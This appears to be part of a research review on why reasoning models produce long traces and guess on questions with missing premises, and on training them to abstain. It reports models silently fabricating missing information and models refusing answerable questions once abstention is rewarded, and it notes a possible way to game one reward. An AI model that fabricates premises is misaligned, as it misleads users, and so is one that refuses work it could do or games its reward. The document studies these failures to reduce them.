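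Both recipes penalize length only in right answers, except that the second gives −1 to a response that exceeds the maximum length. Wrong answers otherwise get 0. If the training set contained an unanswerable question and no response to it counted as right, a trace of 8,000 tokens would get the same reward as one of 80, as long as it stayed within the limit. A recipe can therefore shorten answers to 2 + 3 without directly discouraging long speculation about a missing number.

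The GRPO formula that Gu and colleagues published in May 2026 still uses the averaging, dividing by response length. All of these are research recipes, and large companies may use different ones for their products.

### When no answer checks out

Another hypothesis would explain why unanswerable questions produce the longest traces. During training on problems with answers, a model is rewarded for finding an answer and stopping. It may learn to stop only once an answer passes a check. When a question is missing a premise, every answer depends on an assumption that the question doesn't support, so no answer passes and the model keeps trying new assumptions.

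Models can't be strictly following a rule of stopping after a successful check, since they often continue after one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. A looser rule fits better: a successful check makes stopping more likely but not certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model stops after one in three successful checks and one in nine failed ones. It would make three checks on average when its answer holds up and nine when no answer does. The same rule could therefore produce moderate waste on easy questions and much greater waste on unanswerable ones.

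Some caution after a first answer may be sensible on hard problems. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model's response can change between correct and incorrect while the candidate answer in its trace stays the same, so a stable answer is not a reliable reason to stop.

The hypothesis predicts longer traces on unanswerable questions than on comparable answerable ones. The study by Liu, Liu and colleagues, whose failed traces an earlier section described, gives average token counts for both kinds:

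| Model | Competition, answerable | Competition, unanswerable | Elementary, answerable | Elementary, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | 3,446 | 5,088 | 613 | 1,829 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 7B | 3,169 | 4,878 | 597 | 1,935 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 14B | 2,671 | 3,820 | 384 | 539 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,245 | 4,411 | 1,317 | 1,906 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,768 | 3,713 | 877 | 1,279 |

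Nine of the ten comparisons match the prediction, though the differences for the Qwen3 models on competition problems are negligible. Some of the averages for unanswerable questions look too low. For example, 55% of the Llama model's traces on unanswerable competition problems reached the 10,000-token limit, which alone should put the average above 5,500 tokens.

This explanation fits invented answers less well, because traces that ended in one were typically shorter than those that never finished. A model can evidently stop without a sound answer. Perhaps it checks the arithmetic that follows from its assumption but not the assumption itself, so an invented answer would pass.

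A better test is to give models another reason to stop. If a justified abstention also earns the reward, traces on unanswerable questions should become shorter, even without a charge for length. Gu and colleagues trained two models in this way with plain GRPO:

| Model | Insufficient information, before → after | Well-posed questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | 2,606 → 1,765 tokens | 1,687 → 1,770 tokens |
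| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2,839 → 1,200 tokens | 2,659 → 1,694 tokens |

The distilled model's result is close to what the hypothesis predicts, since only its responses to defective questions became shorter. Qwen3's responses to other questions became shorter too, so some of its change was a general shortening. The averaging in the GRPO formula may also have shortened responses, because it rewards a short successful abstention more strongly per token than a long one. The team ran each training configuration only once.

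Tsvilodub and colleagues found a much smaller effect in four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. After training that rewarded both correct answers and justified abstentions, traces on unanswerable questions fell only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens, while those on answerable ones rose from 1,055 to 1,068. This halved the excess from 206 tokens to 102, but the excess was small to begin with, perhaps because the prompt already told the models to stop once they noticed something was missing. When training also penalized length, traces on unanswerable questions averaged 243 tokens. Most of the text in the original traces was evidently unnecessary for deciding whether to abstain, and training without the length penalty left most of it in place.

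*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) includes a comparison that involved no retraining. On problems with missing premises, traces were much shorter when the model went on to ask for the information than when it didn't. The hypothesis predicts this if asking is another way to finish. But obvious gaps could also make a model both quicker and more likely to ask, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

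The retraining results support a modest version of the hypothesis, that models reason longer on unanswerable questions partly because they have no acceptable way to finish. None of these studies measured whether a failed check makes a model continue.

### Long traces without reinforcement learning

Long traces can also arise from imitation alone. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with the written steps of a standard path-finding algorithm. It solved 80% of new mazes of the same type. They also gave it 100 grids with no walls, which should be the easiest problems. It solved five, and on some of the easiest of these grids it wrote up to the limit of about 32,000 tokens without finding a path.

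The maze model had never seen an empty grid, and the team concludes that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how difficult it is. Unanswerable questions might produce long traces for the same reason, since they are rare in training. But unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for long traces on 2 + 3, or on incomplete school problems, which differ from familiar ones by only a sentence. The maze model also failed at its task, whereas large reasoning models answer trivial questions correctly.

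*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how imperfect imitation can make a model repeat itself. Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student model that can't tell the right step from four other candidates spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and is now the most probable step, so a student that always picks the most probable step will restate the fact again and again.

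With that way of choosing tokens, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated itself in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. Choosing tokens more randomly largely removed the loops, but the student's responses were still longer than the teacher's. The problem might be more severe for questions with a missing premise, since no step leads to a definite answer. Fan and colleagues report repetitive rechecking on such questions, but Pipis and colleagues tested their explanation only on answerable problems.

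Too little reinforcement learning may also keep models from ending their reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that never ended their traces on a noticeable share of prompts. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The report suggests, only as a suspicion, that the small models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

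### Fifty copied responses

Fan and colleagues suggest that long traces on missing-premise questions have a single origin: reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy and format but constrains length too little. They think models trained this way learn to reason excessively in pursuit of a right answer. Some developers also reward extra steps to encourage thoroughness. Distillation then passes the behavior on to models that have had no reinforcement learning.

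To test the last step, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on just 50 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to formulas with undefined variables, then tested it on complete and incomplete GSM8K problems. Its responses became much longer on both, and were now longer on the incomplete problems than on the complete ones, a difference that had not existed before fine-tuning. It also abstained less often.

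The experiment shows that a model can pick up the habit from very little text, and that the habit spreads from meaningless formulas to school word problems. But every training example demonstrated the behaviour the team was looking for. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens on these formulas and abstained on only 6% of them, so the training set probably contained about three abstentions. A model trained to imitate long, failed attempts to answer unanswerable questions can be expected to produce more of them.

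Ordinary distillation data consist largely of successful solutions to answerable problems. A useful control would have been to fine-tune the same model on 50 equally long DeepSeek-R1 responses to such problems. If the model then also wrote at length on incomplete questions, that would suggest that training on long traces in general causes this behaviour. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model described earlier shows that large-scale distillation can produce the same behaviour, but not which of the 800,000 training examples were responsible.

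## Training models on questions that have no answer

If reasoning models guess because abstaining never earns a reward, training them on problems that have no answer and rewarding them for recognising them as unanswerable should reduce the guessing. When several teams tried this, the models usually abstained much more often, but the effect on trace length varied, and some models started to abstain on questions they could have answered.

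### Replacing a tenth of the problems

Shi and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with one change. They replaced 10% of the competition problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable. Responding "I don't know" earned 1 point on those problems and still earned nothing on the rest. The table compares each model after ordinary training and after training on the mixture. The first three columns of figures are refusal rates.

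| Model | Altered competition problems | UMWP (word problems) | SelfAware (factual) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable questions made up a larger share of its training. At 30%, it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. It probably needed the larger share because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, and this one almost never wrote "I don't know" on a mathematics problem. A larger share can also reduce accuracy on answerable problems. Llama's average fell from 36% to 25% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

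These results don't prove that the lack of unanswerable problems caused the guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 30% of the UMWP problems before any of this training, so the mixture raised the refusal rate far above what it was before ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it. A reward for refusing could have this effect regardless of why the model rarely refused.

The rise on SelfAware is striking because the added problems were all mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they tested no answerable factual questions, and a model that had learned to refuse everything outside mathematics would also do very well on SelfAware.

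### Answerable problems alone as a control

Experiments that start from one model and vary the training problems and rewards provide more evidence about the cause. Tong and colleagues ran several, using their benchmark of 274 incomplete problems. A response scores 100 if it asks for the missing information, 50 if it abstains and 0 if it silently makes the information up.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
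|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Answerable problems only | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Mixture, with a reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Mixture, with graded rewards | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Both Qwen models' scores fell by more than half after training only on answerable problems, as the explanation predicts. Llama's score rose slightly, but it started near zero and so could not have fallen much.

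On UMWP, answer-only training cut Qwen3-8B's score on the same scale from 33.5 to 8.8, but the team's separate refusal score rose from 72.6% to 74.1%. The two scores can't come from the same responses, because abstaining 74% of the time would earn at least 37 points on the first scale. Perhaps the refusal test invited the model to say "I don't know". If so, the training made it less likely to abstain unprompted but left its ability to abstain intact.

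In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) ran a similar control with a 3-billion-parameter model. When trained on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions, the model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in their test. The version trained without unanswerable questions refused 4.4%, compared with 9.4% for the original model. However, that version answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, ten percentage points more than the version trained on the mixture.

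This control may exaggerate the effect of ordinary training. The reward in *Abstain-R1* deducts a point for abstaining on an answerable question, whereas typical RLVR gives no credit for abstaining. If the control run kept that deduction, it penalized abstention.

### Credit for a more useful reply

A model that only answers "I don't know" doesn't tell the user what to add to the question. Liang and colleagues therefore gave 0.3 points for abstaining on unanswerable questions and another 0.7 if the explanation matched a reference. One of their problems states that cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y. A model that only answers "I don't know" gets 0.3 points, and one that also points out that y is undefined gets 1.

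After training, the model abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did so on 46.5%. But the small model also abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1, so part of its lead comes from abstaining more readily.

Without the extra 0.7 points, the model still gave a correct explanation on 50.2% of unanswerable questions. It did so on only 8.5% without the earlier stage, in which it imitated written examples. The model seems to have learned to explain gaps mainly by imitation.

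Tong and colleagues assign a reward to each of their five kinds of response: 1 for asking for the premise, 0.6 for a conditional answer, 0.3 for an abstention, −0.3 for a stated assumption and −1 for a silent fabrication. Abstentions became common early in training, while conditional answers and requests for the premise increased more slowly.

With the graded rewards, the models scored 51.7 to 57.2, only 2 to 7 points above the 50 that a program would score by always replying "not enough information", since every problem in the benchmark is incomplete. The graded rewards did preserve more of Qwen3-8B's ordinary ability than the simpler reward for "I don't know". Its GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 88.0% under the simpler reward and 93.9% after answer-only training.

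Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, went a step further and answered the model's request. If the model asks for missing information, the training program supplies the deleted sentence and the model continues. The reward on an incomplete problem is

R = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

where n is the number of turns the model uses before it asks. Asking at once and then solving the problem earns 1. After two wasted turns, the same result earns 0.775. Half the training problems were complete, and an unnecessary request on one of those cost 2 points.

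The team trained four models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised 90.8% of the gaps in incomplete GSM8K problems, up from 4.6%, and its responses shortened from 810 to 479 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B's recognition rate rose from 52.6% to 96.5%, and its responses shortened from 1,271 to 376 tokens. Much of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement in recognition did not require training, since a prompt warning that information might be missing had already raised its rate to 88.9%.

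The trained models rarely objected to complete problems. On a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, the reported precision implies that they wrongly objected to about 3.5% of the complete ones at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.7% at 3 billion. Real users may be less helpful than the training program, which could always supply the exact missing sentence.

### A verdict before the solution

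Gu and colleagues targeted models that detect a gap in a question but answer it anyway. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model begin its reasoning trace with a short audit of the question and a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain.

The reward has four parts. The model earns credit for the right format, for a final response that matches its verdict, and for a correct answer or justified abstention, and it loses a point for abstaining on a well-posed question. The fourth part, worth at most 0.1 either way, depends on length and applies only to failures. Shorter responses score higher among those that wrongly answer a defective question, while longer ones score higher among failed responses to well-posed questions, where more reasoning might have helped.

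The table compares this with two simpler methods. One is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers and justified abstentions, and the other is a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first. Without any of these methods, the two models abstained on 18.6% and 21.1% of defective questions.

| Model | Method | Detects the gap | Abstains | Tokens on defective questions | Correct on well-posed questions |
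|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 | 90.3% |
| | Prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,200 | 96.1% |
| | Prompt only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

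With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. The required format makes this likely, since it allows no reasoning between the verdict and the abstention. Nearly all the remaining failures therefore came from gaps the models missed. Qwen3 still missed 27% of gaps, about as many as with the prompt alone.

The method also lowered accuracy on well-posed questions, by about 5 points for the distilled model and 4 for Qwen3. Most of that loss coincided with new abstentions, on 7.6% and 5.3% of those questions respectively.

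Gu and colleagues tested whether training on defective questions makes models give up on hard problems, and found performance essentially unchanged. They gave the models trained with plain reinforcement learning 450 difficult but solvable problems from Omni-Math, a collection of olympiad mathematics. The share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen3 (two more problems) and from 76.7% to 77.8% for the distilled model (five more). Qwen3's average response shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, with 40% fewer unproductive hesitations.

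We can't conclude that the missing premises caused that reduction in trace length. Fatemi and colleagues also got much shorter traces by training on a few solvable problems, so further reinforcement learning of any kind may have the same effect.

### Charging for what follows the discovery

The reward that Tsvilodub and colleagues call SURE targets the part of the trace that comes after the model has noticed a gap. It is

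r = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here, a is 1 for a correct answer or justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence stating that needed information is missing. Another language model reads the trace sentence by sentence to find k.

Suppose a model writes at sentence 10 that the discount is missing, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains. Three quarters of the trace comes after that sentence, so the reward is 0.625. If the model had stopped at sentence 12, the reward would have been about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing discount later, but in practice the traces mostly became shorter.

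The team trained four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward and two alternatives. One alternative rewarded only correctness, and the other also penalized each token beyond a minimum length.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
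| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Correctness and a charge per token | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

All three rewards made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. For SURE, the paper's summary gives an average gain of 14.7%, while its results section gives 17.5 percentage points. SURE also shortened traces by 44% on average across both kinds of question.

This comparison most clearly separates failure to abstain from overlong reasoning, because rewarding only correctness improved abstention but hardly shortened the traces. Penalizing every token shortened them most, but it also removed reasoning that the models needed.

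### When abstaining takes over

Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain too often. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on answerable multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and the team varied the reward r for "I don't know". Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

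| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 answered 67.5%. Granite began abstaining on most questions as soon as the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen3's average was above every threshold in the table, and it never switched completely to abstaining. The test had only about 100 questions, but the pattern matches the always-abstain runs in *Honesty Is a Race*.

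Granite failed in the opposite way on competition mathematics, where it originally gave the answer "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems. With a reward of −0.25, it never learned to abstain, because its training attempts contained almost no abstentions to reinforce.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why models get stuck. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention c and a wrong answer 0. Standard training maximises the average reward,

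P(right) + c × P(abstain)

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention c = 0.4, then 16 responses to a hard problem with one right answer, three wrong ones and twelve abstentions earn an average reward of 0.3625. The right answer is 0.64 above that average and each wrong answer is 0.36 below it. These differences sum to −0.45 for the four answers and +0.45 for the twelve abstentions, so the update makes abstaining more likely. As abstentions approach 100%, the model answers too rarely for training to reinforce right answers, even if it could now solve the problem, and the training signal shrinks towards zero.

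Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that hardly ever answers correctly has a strong incentive to change. In training, each right answer in a group receives a weight of (1 − c)/S + c/(S + F), where S is the number of right answers and F the number of abstentions. Each abstention receives c/(S + F), and wrong answers receive nothing. (The method also adds a small smoothing constant, left out here.)

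In the example, the right answer has a weight of 0.63, each abstention has a weight of 0.03, and the average is 0.0625. Relative to that average, the four attempts that try to answer now total +0.38 and the abstentions total −0.38, so the same 16 attempts push the model towards trying to answer. If none of the attempts were right, only the term that penalises wrong answers would remain, and training would favour abstaining.

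The formula also determines how often a model should attempt a problem. If its attempts succeed with probability q, the objective is highest when the model always tries if q is at least c, and otherwise tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. That fraction is never zero, so always abstaining is never the best policy. This guarantee applies to exact probabilities, but a real group of 16 responses that all abstain still gives no training signal, which may be why the method worked better with more responses per problem.

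In a simple maze task with an easy safe square, agents trained with standard methods always went to that square when c was 0.3 or higher. In mathematics, a standard method with c = 0.4 trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the same model solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

For their main mathematics experiment, Arora and colleagues trained one model to follow five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME problems, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut Qwen3-4B-Base's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The starting error rate is high partly by design, because the boldest instruction tells the model to answer even when unsure. If the model never abstained under that instruction, its success rate fell from about 21% to 18%, and it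 abstained on about 73% of the problems under the most cautious one. In that case, about two in three of the answers it gave under the most cautious instruction were right, compared with one in five under the boldest.

The same model also did well on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history and medicine. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer with the share of its abstentions that were justified, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. The ordinary model Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.590. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the cautious instruction rather than the training.

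The training set consisted of ordinary mathematics problems with answers, but the habit of abstaining carried over to questions without answers. Rewarding models for abstaining on problems that are too hard can therefore reduce guessing, as can training them on unanswerable problems. The lack of a reward for abstaining seems to explain guessing better than the lack of unanswerable questions in training.

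### Prompts, short examples and switching reasoning off

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) describing when to abstain helped on AbstentionBench, and a prompt matched or slightly beat plain reinforcement learning on abstention in Gu and colleagues' tests. Liang and colleagues gave their original 3-billion-parameter model five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable. The model then refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and 23.2% of answerable ones, up from 18.8%.

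When Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty, it scored only 9.6 out of 100 on their benchmark. Telling a model that information may be missing works better, but someone has to anticipate the problem. Such warnings can also make models ignore simple requests, as happened in DNR Bench when models were told to expect traps.

To shorten traces, Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses. They sampled ten per training problem, discarded the wrong ones and trained the model to prefer short responses to the longest. In some versions they cut the short responses further, for example by keeping only the first correct solution and one that confirmed it. The retrained model used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 with about the same accuracy. But this procedure doesn't train the model to abstain, because every response to a problem without a correct answer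 would be discarded.

A model could also decide whether to write a reasoning trace. Qwen3-32B's results on S1-Bench suggest that skipping the trace on very easy questions would remove most of the text. Choosing whether to write one would help much less with incomplete problems, since Qwen3-235B-A22B scored very low on Tong and colleagues' benchmark both with and without a trace.

### Which fault each measure fixes

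The table shows how much each measure changed response length. Where it gives two figures, they are for the distilled DeepSeek model and Qwen3 in Gu and colleagues' tests.

| Measure | Length, answerable | Length, unanswerable | Abstains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for short correct responses (Chen and colleagues) | −49% | no training signal | no training signal |
| Reward for justified abstention (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | +1% | −7% | yes |
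| Reward for justified abstention (Gu and colleagues) | +5%, −36% | −32%, −58% | yes |
| Prompt to check for missing information (Gu and colleagues) | −38%, −46% | −73%, −66% | yes |
| SURE (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | −35% | −53% | yes |
| Judge-Then-Solve (Gu and colleagues) | −50%, −70% | −87%, −88% | yes |

Rewarding abstention reliably changes the final answer, but its effect on length is unpredictable. The measures that fix both the answer and the length specify when the model should stop as well as what it should say. Gu and colleagues' test prompt also did this, with an instruction to answer in as few tokens as possible.

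None of the abstention studies tested sums as easy as 2 + 3. Their answerable questions range from school word problems to graduate-level science, so the reductions in reasoning length on those questions don't show how much unnecessary reasoning would remain on trivial ones.

### Small models and familiar tests

Most of the models these teams trained to abstain have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The exceptions are the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models in Gu and colleagues' study and a 14-billion-parameter model in Tong and colleagues' study. Leading commercial models are far larger and go through many more kinds of training. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, but we can't tell from that result which part of its training was responsible.

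The tests also resemble the training. Gu and colleagues trained on part of Fan and colleagues' missing-premise collection and tested on another part, along with four sets from AbstentionBench. Liang and colleagues drew their imitation examples and most of their test from the same AbstentionBench sets. Tong and colleagues used the same scheme to reward and score their models. A model could do well on such tests by recognising how researchers typically make a problem unanswerable, which may not help with the vague questions people actually ask.

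Unanswerable questions are also probably much rarer in ordinary use than in most of these studies, where they made up between 10% and 60% of the training problems. If five in every hundred questions had no answer, the *Abstain-R1* model would, at the rates in its own test, abstain correctly on about three of them and wrongly on about 19 of the other 95. It would have answered some of those 19 incorrectly anyway. The distilled model with Judge-Then-Solve would abstain correctly on four and wrongly on seven. Qiu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model would abstain correctly on four and wrongly on about two, but only on school problems like the ones it trained on.
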